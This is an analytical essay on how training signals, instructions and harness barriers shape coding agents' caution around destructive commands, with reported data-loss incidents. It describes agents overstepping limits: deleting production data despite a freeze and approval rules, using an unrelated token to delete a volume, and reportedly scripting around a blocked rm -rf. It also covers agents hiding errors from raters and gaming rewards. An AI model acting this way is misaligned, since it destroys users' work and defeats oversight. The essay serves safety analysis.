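# Training coding agents to handle destructive and irreversible operations with care

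## Coding agents, destructive operations and the training signals

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by issuing commands and edits in a loop, reading each result before the next step. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. A developer types an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, changes them and runs tests, using the developer's tools and often the developer's access. With these tools, it can remove a folder, overwrite a colleague's work, wipe a database or change a live service, sometimes within seconds of a vague request.

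A destructive operation removes or overwrites data, history or a running service. It is also irreversible if nobody can undo the effect with the backups, history and access available at the time. Developers use training, written instructions and technical barriers to try to make agents stop before dangerous operations and proceed with everything else. The training draws partly on human judgements of agent behaviour, but few of those judgements concern a disaster. It is an open question whether such sparse feedback can teach reliable caution.

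### One task, step by step

The harness is the program around the model that supplies instructions, runs the model's commands and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex CLI, the version of OpenAI's agent that runs in a terminal. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, a message about permissions, the name of the current folder and finally the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model produces a message to the user. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from first instruction to last action.

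Two details of this loop matter for caution. The model's only information about a file is what its prompt contains, which is mostly the output of earlier commands. Asking the user a question also ends the agent's turn, so it stops working.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists "clean the folder" among simple instructions that can mask dangerous operations. Suppose a user gives that instruction for a folder containing a small data project under Git, the version-control program that records a project's history as snapshots called commits. The folder holds a `build` directory of compiled output and some log files, all of which the project's ignore list tells Git to disregard. It also holds `load.py`, an existing script that the user edited this morning, and `experiment.py`, a new file containing an afternoon's work. The user has committed neither the edits nor the new file.

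The agent lists the directory, then runs `git status`, which shows `load.py` as modified and `experiment.py` as untracked, meaning that Git has no record of it. `git clean -xfd` would delete the build output, the logs and the experiment. `git clean -Xfd`, with a capital X, would delete only files covered by the ignore list, so it would keep the experiment. Without any X, `git clean -fd` would delete the experiment and leave the build output and logs that the user wanted removed. The agent could also add `-n`, which lists what would be deleted without deleting it, or stop and ask about `experiment.py`.

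### What the operations do

`git clean` removes files that Git does not track. According to its manual page, the command does nothing by default without the `-f` flag. This protects a person who types the command carelessly, but does little to stop an agent that routinely adds the flag. *Stashing and Cleaning*, a chapter of Git's handbook, warns that there is often no way to get the files back. It recommends `git stash --all` as a safer option, which clears the folder just as thoroughly but saves the contents so the user can restore them.

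`git reset --hard` moves the current branch (a named line of commits) to a chosen commit and makes the files on disk match it. This discards edits to tracked files. It also deletes untracked files that are in the way of files Git needs to write, which Git's manual page for reset mentions in one line. Git's *Reset Demystified* describes the `--hard` option as one of very few cases in which Git destroys data.

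Even so, much of what a hard reset appears to destroy is still there. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* works through an example with five commits, in which a hard reset to the third removes the last two from the project's log. Git keeps a local record of where the branch has pointed, called the reflog. The user can find the last commit's identifier there and create a new branch at that commit, which restores both. If the reflog is gone too, `git fsck --full` can still list commits that nothing points to. Reflog entries expire after 30 days by default, according to adamj.eu's *Git* (2024), a post on `git reset`, and Git eventually deletes old commits that nothing refers to. Uncommitted edits can't be recovered this way, although content already staged with `git add` may survive as a loose object in Git's database. A gentler variant, `git reset --keep`, aborts if it would overwrite local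 changes.

Git normally rejects an upload that would drop commits from a team's shared branch, but a force push (`git push --force`) switches that check off. If a colleague has uploaded a commit that the sender doesn't have, the force push removes it from the branch. The work may survive in someone's own copy, according to Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams. According to Git's documentation on pushing, the option `--force-with-lease` overwrites the shared branch only if it is still at the commit the sender expects.

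The remaining operations can affect more than a Git repository. `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything below it without confirmation, and nothing goes to the desktop's recycle bin. If the folder includes the hidden `.git` directory, the local history and the reflog are deleted too. Dropping a database table removes the table and all its rows. Deleting a cloud volume removes a virtual disk at a hosting company and any databases or uploads on it. Deploying to production replaces the running version of a service that people are using, which can do harm even if nothing is deleted.

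### The situation decides what is irreversible

For every operation above, the same command can be recoverable in one case and irreversible in another, depending on the state of the user's work. Suppose two users each tell an agent to "reset the branch", and both agents run `git reset --hard` with the same target. The user who had committed her work can recover it in a minute, but the user who had been editing all morning without a commit loses those edits.

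| Operation | Recoverable if | Final if |
|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | the work was in a commit that Git still holds | the work was edits since the last commit |
| `git clean -xfd` | a rebuild regenerates the files | a hand-written file had no other copy |
| Force push | someone's copy still has the old commits | no other copy of them remains |
| `rm -rf` | a backup or remote copy holds the folder | the folder was the only copy |
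| Dropping a table | a recent backup exists, or the change is still inside an open transaction that the database can cancel | the rows that matter are newer than any backup |
| Deleting a cloud volume | a snapshot exists independently of the volume | the snapshots went with the volume |
| Deploying to production | the old version can go back up and no data changed | the new version has already altered records, sent emails or charged cards |

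A list of dangerous commands is a poor guide to danger. Forbidding `git clean` would stop an agent from using it to clear out build output, but an agent that runs it routinely will sooner or later delete an untracked file that someone needs, such as `experiment.py`. The agent has to check the state of the folder before running the command, and anyone who scores its behaviour afterwards needs to know that state too.

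The authorised scope of an instruction is the set of targets and actions that it permits, whether stated or plainly implied. "Clean the folder" plainly implies the logs and the compiled output. It probably doesn't imply the experiment, but a user who had given up on the experiment might have meant to include it. Permission-seeking, which means stopping before an action to ask whether it should go ahead, is worthwhile here. If the folder had contained only build output and no rule required a question, the same question would have been over-asking. A model can't avoid both unauthorised deletions and over-asking by asking more or less across the board.

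### Three training signals

Training needs a score for what the agent did, and the three kinds that matter here can give different results for the same folder. The cleaning task might produce three rollouts. In the wiping rollout, the agent runs `git clean -xfd` and reports that the folder is clean. In the selective rollout, it runs `git clean -Xfd` and mentions that it kept `experiment.py`. In the asking rollout, before deleting anything, it lists the files and asks whether to delete `experiment.py`.

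A preference comparison is a judgement that one of two outputs or rollouts is better. Developers collect many of these and train a reward model on them, a second model that assigns each output a score r. The usual link between scores and judgements is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's judgements as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

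Which rollout this rewards in the example depends on what the judge sees. A judge who reads the commands and knows what was in `experiment.py` will put the wiping rollout last. One who sees only the closing messages may well put it first, because its message describes a finished job and the asking rollout's describes an unfinished one. The formula also models only how often people prefer A, with no term for how much worse B was. If 95% of judges prefer A, the fitted gap is about 3, whether B had a clumsy summary or destroyed an afternoon's work. A developer can collect a strength rating with each choice, but the formula would have to be extended to include it.

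A rule-based reward comes from checking behaviour against written criteria, usually with another model as the grader. Suppose the criterion is that the agent may delete without permission only what a build can regenerate. If the logs count as build output, the wiping rollout fails and the other two pass. The developer can account for severity by attaching a large penalty to one violation. The reward also depends on how the criterion is worded. If it were "asks before any deletion", the selective rollout would fail, although it did what most users would want. A grader given only the command, without the earlier `git status` output, can't apply the first criterion.

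The third signal is task success. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt (a rollout) gets a score, and training makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely. The score can come from a reward model or a rule, but for coding it often comes from an automatic check, such as whether the tests pass. Here the check might be that no untracked or ignored files remain and that the project still builds. Assuming the build doesn't need `experiment.py`, the wiping rollout scores 1. The selective rollout scores 0 because `experiment.py` is still there, and the asking rollout scores 0 because nobody is present to answer. A more careful check would stop penalizing the selective rollout for keeping the file. To stop penalizing the asking rollout, training needs either to give credit for a well-placed question or to include a simulated user, which is a model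 or script that plays the user.

Readers can therefore infer very little about an agent's caution from the phrase "trained with feedback" unless they know what the score measured and what the judge or checker could see. This doesn't mean that any one signal is the right one.

### Three sources of caution

Suppose the folder ends up clean and `experiment.py` is still there. The model may have learned in training to leave such files alone, it may have been following instructions to do so, or the harness may have blocked the deletion.

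Current products combine all of these. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user that made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded rollouts in which the model did not revert them. OpenAI also added text to the prompt in Codex CLI so that the agent would clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding. The agent's commands run in a sandbox that by default disables network access and limits file edits to the current workspace.

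The sandbox would stop a force push to a remote server, because that needs the network, and it would stop an `rm -rf` aimed at the user's other projects. It would not protect `experiment.py`, which is inside the workspace, where the agent can freely edit and delete files. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools the user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits. A connected database tool could therefore drop a table without being blocked by the sandbox. Bolin also reports that the message describing the sandbox to the model includes instructions on when to ask for permission to run a command, so the instructions and the barrier work closely together.

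Other harnesses have more barriers. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes OpenDev, an open-source agent with five safety layers. The first is text in the prompt, including a security policy and guidance on Git. The other four belong to the harness:

- restrictions on which tools the model can use, including a planning mode with read-only tools
- an approval system with manual, semi-automatic and automatic levels
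- checks inside the tools, among them a blocklist of dangerous command patterns
- scripts supplied by the user that can block a call before it runs

Bui wants no single failure to compromise the whole system. That is sensible engineering, but a blocklist matches only the text of a command, and the text of `git clean -xfd` is the same whether or not there is an experiment in the folder.

The layering that makes a product safer also makes its record harder to read. A simple way to see this is to write the chance of permanent loss in a session as a product:

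P(loss) = P(something irreplaceable is at risk) × P(the model issues the destructive command) × P(the harness lets it through)

The second factor reflects both training and instructions, and each factor is conditional on the ones before it. Suppose something irreplaceable is at risk in 2% of sessions, the model issues the command in 20% of those, and the harness stops half of the attempts. The loss rate is 0.2%. A model that issues the command in only 10% of those sessions, in a harness that stops nothing, has the same loss rate. Counting losses therefore doesn't show that the first model is twice as likely to issue the command when something irreplaceable is at risk.

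A single session without a loss is even weaker evidence that the model is careful. The user may have already committed the experiment, so there was nothing to be cautious about. Or the model may have attempted the deletion and the user may have prevented the loss by declining to approve it. A log of attempted commands distinguishes a model that never tried from one that the harness stopped. Testing whether the model learned caution or was following instructions requires running the same model on a disposable copy of the same folder, with the cautionary text and the barriers removed, so that any remaining restraint comes from the model.

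## What reported data losses show

Nobody has published a rerun of that kind for the best-known losses. The public evidence is mostly accounts by developers who lost data, sometimes with a reply from the company that made the agent or hosted the data. Four of these cases, from July 2025 to July 2026, have enough detail to reconstruct, and each involves a different product.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

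Replit sells a service in which an agent builds and runs software from a user's description. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing it and posting about the results. The project was under a "code and action freeze", a period in which nothing in the live system should change, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Beatrice Nolan reported for Fortune that the agent nevertheless wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from the live database.

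Nolan's report doesn't give the command, and it's not much clearer why the agent ran it. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run unauthorised commands after "panicking" at queries that came back empty. If they did, the agent may have assumed the database was broken or already empty, but this is a guess.

The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, since the agent could still write to the live database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this should never have been possible. Replit then started automatically separating development and production databases, and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The agent had also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data manually.

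### Claude Code and 2.5 years of coursework

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. He hosts its course platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and manages it with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing the existing resources it manages. `terraform apply` creates whatever is in the description but missing from the state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything the state file lists.

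Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* dates the loss to the night of 26 February 2026. He had asked Claude Code to add a new website to his existing setup. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He was also on a new computer and had left Terraform's state file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing system and began building it again. In an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the plan was to create a hundred resources when he expected five or six. The agent was already carrying out the plan because he was running the agent in skip-permissions mode, which lets it act without waiting for approval.

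He stopped it and told it to delete only the new duplicates. According to the interview, he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first.

While the agent worked, Grigorev fetched an archive containing the old state file and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, overwriting the current state file with one that listed the production system, and Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner than removing resources through AWS's own commands. That would have been reasonable before the overwrite, when the state file listed only duplicates. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with every snapshot that Grigorev could see.

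Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The missing state file explains the duplicates, but `terraform destroy` could not have deleted the production system until the agent swapped the files.

Grigorev's two accounts differ on whether the agent sought permission. In his post, he writes that the plan looked logical and he didn't stop it. In the interview, he remembers agreeing to a suggestion. In both accounts, he knew about the command in advance and let it go ahead. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for the user to type "yes", but Grigorev mentions an auto-approve command in his timeline, which skips that confirmation.

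AWS support found a snapshot that was invisible from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows.

### PocketOS and the staging volume

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings and customer records. It hosted its data with Railway, and its developers used Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes a routine task the agent was doing in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. Nobody had told it to delete anything, and it did not seek permission first.

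The agent found a token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway's API a `volumeDelete` request. The volume contained production data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked.

Several barriers were missing. Crane's team had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete volumes. Crane claims that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted at all. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that were available but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands.

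The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane, writing on the Saturday, says it happened the previous afternoon and refers to 23 April as the day before the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page has the same date for the deletion.

Accounts differ on whether the data was recovered, mostly because they describe different stages of the incident. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane had only a three-month-old backup and no answer from Railway on whether it could recover the rest. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes that stage and reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The API request had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate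 off-site copies in case of disaster. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. The next day Matt Shumer, a technology investor who runs OthersideAI, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he had given Codex a cleanup task in its high-autonomy Ultra mode. A sub-agent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of the job, reportedly got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, a command to delete his home folder. Shumer stopped the process partway.

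Three days after Shumer's post, the developer Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had deleted his entire production database. Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that the model had decided, unprompted, to run "destructive integration tests", presumably tests that empty a database and refill it with known data. The AI Incident Database lists the case as happening during local testing, so the agent may have mistaken a live database for a disposable one, but too few details are public to be sure. Lemos was using Full Access mode, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*. Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare* reports that Lemos had earlier blamed Shumer's loss on overly broad permissions.

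A third developer, Joey Kudish, complained that the model completed his task correctly but then did damage during cleanup, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Users complained that the model had not asked before deleting. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes two developers' losses as irreversible.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained the deletions in a statement about "a handful of reports" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said they most commonly happened when users had enabled full access and were running Codex without its sandbox or auto review, a feature designed to detect and block risky actions (Techzine, *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*). In that setting, the model tried to override `$HOME` to define a temporary directory but deleted `$HOME` itself, which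 Sottiaux called an "honest mistake".

`$HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that programs can look up, and it normally holds the path of the user's personal folder. An agent might change it so that a program under test writes its settings to a disposable folder. Sottiaux's statement does not include details of the error, but an agent could, for example, run `export HOME=/tmp/test`, test the program, and then run `rm -rf "$HOME"` to clean up. If the `rm` command runs in a fresh shell, the change no longer applies, and `$HOME` again refers to the user's own folder.

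This explains Shumer's loss well. It doesn't obviously explain Lemos's, since a test can empty the wrong database without any confusion about `$HOME`. Sottiaux's phrase "most commonly" allows for other causes.

In July, Sottiaux promised to update the developer message (standing instructions to the model), do more to steer users toward safer permission modes, and add safeguards to the harness. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes these promises and his assurance that a detailed post-mortem would follow.

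Accounts of what OpenAI had done by August are second-hand. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), relaying The Decoder's reporting, says that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion before running it and that users can no longer switch on full access unintentionally. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, stronger automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and added reinforcement learning. Only Daily News mentions reinforcement learning, and it doesn't describe the tasks, rewards or results, so I would treat that claim as unconfirmed. Even if it is right, the training arrived together with new instructions and barriers, so any later drop in complaints could come from any of the three.

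### Which failures a question could prevent

The agents in these cases went wrong in different ways.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing breach of a rule | The agent has a rule against the action, and acts anyway | Replit and the code freeze |
| Wrong target | The command does its usual job on the wrong thing | `terraform destroy` with the production state file; probably Lemos's database |
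| Misjudged consequence | The agent picks out what it means to delete, but is wrong about what the deletion will affect | PocketOS |
| Slip in execution | The command does something other than what the agent meant | Shumer's home folder |

The PocketOS deletion looks to me more like a mistaken guess than a knowing breach, though Crane would put it in the top row because the agent wrote that it had broken its rules. The rule the agent quoted forbids destructive *Git* commands, such as force pushes and hard resets, unless the user explicitly requests them. Deleting a cloud volume clearly goes against the purpose of that rule, but a model can do it without violating the rule's literal wording.

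A confirmation question prevents a loss only if the agent asks it, the question accurately describes what is about to happen, and the user says no. Each kind of failure undermines a different one of these conditions.

Asking for permission helps most when an agent would otherwise knowingly break a rule. Replit's agent did not follow its instructions to get approval, which applied whether or not it could tell that the situation was risky. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev recalls a similar story from social media, in which Codex found `rm -rf` blocked and wrote a Python script to do the same deletion. If the story is accurate, Codex should have treated the block as a signal to stop and ask.

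Misjudged consequences are harder to address, because an agent that is wrongly confident a volume holds only staging data sees little reason to ask before deleting it. A habit of asking before deleting any storage volume would still have worked at PocketOS, since `volumeDelete` is plainly a deletion whatever the volume contains. The agent might well have passed its mistake on to the user by asking "May I delete this staging volume?", but a developer would probably have wondered why a credential problem called for deleting a volume.

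Grigorev's case shows what happens when an agent's question doesn't specify what will be deleted. He was told about the command and let it run because he and the agent had the same mistaken belief about the state file. A list of what `terraform destroy` was about to remove would have included the production database. He had asked for such a list earlier, when the agent was deleting resources individually. Before the final command, it would have helped if the agent had checked the state file again and then asked him about the resources by name.

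With a slip in execution, the agent doesn't recognize that its command is dangerous, so it has no reason to ask. It intends only to remove a temporary folder it made a minute ago. Asking about every such folder would be over-asking, and a user who was asked "May I remove my temporary folder?" would say yes. More caution about whether to delete therefore does little to prevent these slips. Checking what the command will delete would help, for example by printing the full path first. The harness can also run this check, even when the agent has no doubts. Shumer's reported command contained the literal path of his home folder, so an approval prompt showing that text would have given him a good chance to refuse.

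Even that would not catch every slip. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex user on Windows who asked the agent to audit the logs of earlier sessions. The agent built a command that put a log file where the shell expected a program, so the shell ran the log as a script. The log began with the model's own safety instructions, which quoted `rm -rf $HOME` as an example of something never to run. The example was in backticks, which mark code in documentation but tell this shell to run what is inside them, so the shell deleted the home directory. The agent had issued a command to inspect a log, and nothing about that task would prompt a question. A sandbox that protected the home directory would have helped, as would a backup.

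A human reviewer labeling these cases for training is likely to mark them all "should have asked" if they see only the outcome. That label is right for Replit, but a better one for the `$HOME` deletions would be "should have checked the path". Labeling those "should have asked" would teach the agent to interrupt users about temporary folders without correcting the actual error.

Scoring by outcome could also lead a reviewer to rate the losses of Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane as minor, because all three got their data back. But neither Grigorev nor the agent could see the copy that was used to restore his data, and Crane spent more than a day believing that three months of bookings were gone. An agent can only be careful about what it can find out before it acts, so both deletions should have been treated as irreversible.

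### Confessions are weak evidence of cause

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, had not read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. He presents this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing". Replit's agent wrote a similar statement, apologizing for a "catastrophic failure on my part".

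A model generates such a message in the same way as any other text. Its prompt now contains the rules, the commands, their results and a question from a plainly upset user. The model writes an explanation that fits this material rather than looking up a stored reason for its earlier choice. A different model that was given the same log and told the log was its own would probably confess just as fluently to actions it didn't take.

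The confessions in these cases also have faults. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and Lemkin told Fortune that he would no longer rely on what it said about the deletion either. In the PocketOS message, the agent treats a rule about Git as though it covered cloud volumes. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises skepticism about details the chatbot reported about itself.

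I think the agents' confessions have some value as evidence. We can check a claim about actions, such as "I didn't read the documentation," against the session log. The log can't settle a claim about what led to the command, such as "I guessed that it would be scoped to staging," unless the agent wrote something like it beforehand. Text from before the action deserves more weight because it was in the prompt when the model produced the command. Grigorev's agent gave its reason for using `terraform destroy` before running it, and the swapped state file explains the rest, so his case is the best-supported entry in the table. The Replit and PocketOS entries rely heavily on confessions, and full logs could change either of them.

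### Who reports a loss, and out of how many sessions

People write about agents that destroy something and have little reason to write about ones that stop to ask. Reports of losses spread when they involve a well-known victim, a striking confession or a newly released model. A developer who loses an hour's edits probably retypes them without reporting the loss. Public cases therefore make the typical failure look more dramatic than it is, and they probably miss most of the small ones. Some reports will also wrongly blame the agent, since a forgotten script on the same machine can reset a folder too.

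The missing session count is a bigger problem. Suppose "a handful" means five deletions. The rate is one in 2,000 if they came from 10,000 full-access sessions, and one in 2 million if they came from 10 million. Sottiaux called such incidents extremely rare, but without the count nobody outside OpenAI can check this, or tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol was worse than the models before it. Lemos wrote that no other model had ever done this to him, but that is one user's experience.

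The same gap limits what the cases show about protections. Vaughan points out in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that none of the reported Sol deletions happened with either Codex's sandbox or its approval prompts turned on. This is decent evidence that the protections work, but a count of losses doesn't show that the model itself behaves better when they are on.

Case reports also cannot show whether the August remedies worked. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger blames a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, for damage costing more than $10,000. If the complaint is accurate, destructive mistakes did not end with GPT-5.6, but they may have become much rarer or stayed just as common.

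## How little rare accidents contribute to preference data

When a developer collects preference comparisons at random, almost all of them come from uneventful sessions. Incident reports have the opposite problem because they include only the accidents.

The rates in this example are assumed for easy arithmetic; replaying sessions gives measured rates. Suppose 2 in 10,000 rollouts contain a destructive mistake and 10% pause to ask the user something. A developer draws 50,000 random pairs of rollouts and has a rater pick the better one in each. The pairs contain 100,000 rollouts, so about 20 pairs include a destructive mistake. In 18% of pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9,000, one rollout paused to ask and the other didn't, which is 450 times the number of pairs that include a destructive mistake.

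Collecting more comparisons doesn't change this ratio. Even well-resourced projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgements, according to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026). With 500,000 comparisons, the developer would have 200 accident pairs and 90,000 pairs about asking.

If raters mildly dislike interruptions and choose the rollout that didn't ask in 55% of the 9,000 pairs, they cast 4,950 votes against asking and 4,050 for it, a margin of 900. The 20 pairs with an accident produce a margin of only 20, even if raters reject the destructive rollout every time. The other rollout asked a question in about two of those 20 pairs, so only about two votes directly favor asking over destroying something.

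Counting votes overstates the problem in one respect, because a reward model can score different features of a rollout separately. If "destroyed the user's work" were one of those features, 20 unanimous votes could give it a very low score, whatever the other pairs implied about questions. But a rollout that deletes `experiment.py` looks much like a harmless cleanup. The command is the same, the closing message is similar, and the main difference is one line of `git status` output. If the reward model doesn't detect that line, both sets of votes affect how it scores the same behavior, running `git clean` without asking.

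The 20 votes may not be unanimous either. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labelers. Raters would surely agree more about a wiped database than about most pairs of replies. But if they rejected the destructive rollout only 63% of the time, the safe rollouts would win 10 or fewer of the 20 pairs about one time in six.

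### What raters see and what they reward

A rater can penalize a loss only if they see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs graphics drivers from a terminal. Both runs the rater compares contain an error, but in one the agent has sent its error messages to `/dev/null`, which discards them. The rater sees no error in that run, assumes there was none and prefers it.

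Lang and colleagues prove that if training on such judgements produces a policy worse than the best one available, that policy makes its results look better than they are, sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, or does both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more pairs would not help, but giving the rater a listing of the folder before and after the run might.

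`git clean` normally prints the name of each file it deletes, and the `-q` flag suppresses that list. If raters prefer tidy output, training would favour using the flag.

Luck also distorts the comparisons, because a careless action that happens to do no harm can be preferred. Suppose 1% of rollouts run a cleanup command without checking the folder, and 2% of those destroy something, which gives the same 2 accidents in 10,000 rollouts. About 970 of the 50,000 pairs then compare an unchecked but harmless cleanup with a rollout that took no such risk. If raters choose the unchecked cleanup 55% of the time because it finished sooner, these pairs favor skipping the check by 97 votes, while the pairs with accidents count against it by 20. If each accident loses 40 hours of work, an unchecked cleanup loses 48 minutes on average to save a few seconds. A rater who judged the decision by what the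 agent could have known would mark all of these cleanups as careless, including the ones that did no harm.

Questions are also at a disadvantage when raters judge a single reply, because the raters never see what the user's answer would have led to. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) argues that such raters may find an answer more helpful than a question even when the answer is wrong. *STaR-GATE* (2024) cites a 2023 finding by Shaikh and colleagues that training on human feedback was associated with fewer follow-up questions. These papers concern chatbots, where a wrong answer usually means the user has to send another message.

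In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), annotators instead judge a clarifying question by the final answer it leads to, and ties go to the direct answer so that the model doesn't ask needlessly. This would help with ordinary ambiguity, but when accidents are rare, nearly every deletion would have been harmless without a question, so nearly every pair would be a tie and the preferred response would be to delete without asking.

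The bias can also favour asking. Cursor trains its Composer model partly on the responses of live users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward never penalized code the model hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was dropping and changed the reward. The post also reports that feedback usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit, so a user who discovers a missing file a week later would probably be too late to affect the score.

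### Scores where there is little data

A reward model scores any rollout, including kinds that were rare in its training data. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025), a conceptual proposal, argues that the parts of a reward model that handle rare cases get little training signal and therefore produce overconfident and inconsistent scores. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by moving the agent towards outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that an ordinary reward model doesn't indicate which scores are unreliable, so training treats them all alike.

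*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows that a single misleading comparison can make preference training fail. In its example, the best of three options has plenty of comparisons and a poor one has only one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an option that is one point worse still wins about 27% of the time, so the poor option may win its only comparison by luck. Several common methods then overrate it, including direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. With a probability of at least about 10%, the result falls more than 0.15 short of the best achievable reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the trained model close to the original, a common safeguard, doesn't prevent this failure.

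Rashidinejad and Tian also prove the reverse case, in which a good option with few comparisons loses by chance and becomes less likely after training. This could happen to a well-placed question about an unusual deletion. Both proofs show that such cases exist, but not how common they are in practice.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces a bad output 2% of the time and a flawed reward gives that output the highest score. After training, the probability of each output is proportional to its original probability times exp(score/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimization. With an assumed score advantage of 0.2 and a λ of 0.05, the multiplier is e⁴, or about 55, and the bad output rises from 2% to just over half of all outputs.

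Reinforcement learning can discourage a destructive action only if the agent takes that action during training. If accidents occur in 2 of every 10,000 rollouts, a run with 16 rollouts on each of 1,000 tasks would include about three. Under some methods, which score each rollout against the others on the same task, the roughly 997 tasks without an accident would provide no signal about avoiding one. Training also can't reward an agent for asking for confirmation if it never does so.

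One proposed remedy is to give rewards less weight where they are uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that this cut reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly for behaviour that people don't want, by 93.6% in simple grid worlds. The method could backfire for deletions, because the penalty for a rare accident is also uncertain, and discounting it towards zero would make the accident look neutral. Subtracting points for uncertainty would be safer, but it would also discourage harmless but unusual commands.

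### When asking pays

More asking is not automatically better, so training needs a standard for when a question is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the user doesn't want the action, L the loss if it happens anyway, a the chance that the user catches the problem when asked, and c the cost of the interruption. If the agent proceeds, the expected cost is qL. If it asks, the user pays c for certain and still suffers the loss whenever they fail to catch the problem, which adds q(1 − a)L. Asking is cheaper if

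c + q(1 − a)L < qL, which simplifies to aqL > c

The agent should therefore ask if q is greater than c/(aL). The figures below are again assumptions.

| Situation | L | c | a | Ask if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week's work at risk, attentive user | 40 hours | 1 minute | 1 | 1 in 2,400 |
| A week's work at risk, user catches half of problems | 40 hours | 1 minute | 0.5 | 1 in 1,200 |
| A week's work at risk, user away for two hours and the agent has to wait | 40 hours | 2 hours | 1 | 1 in 20 |
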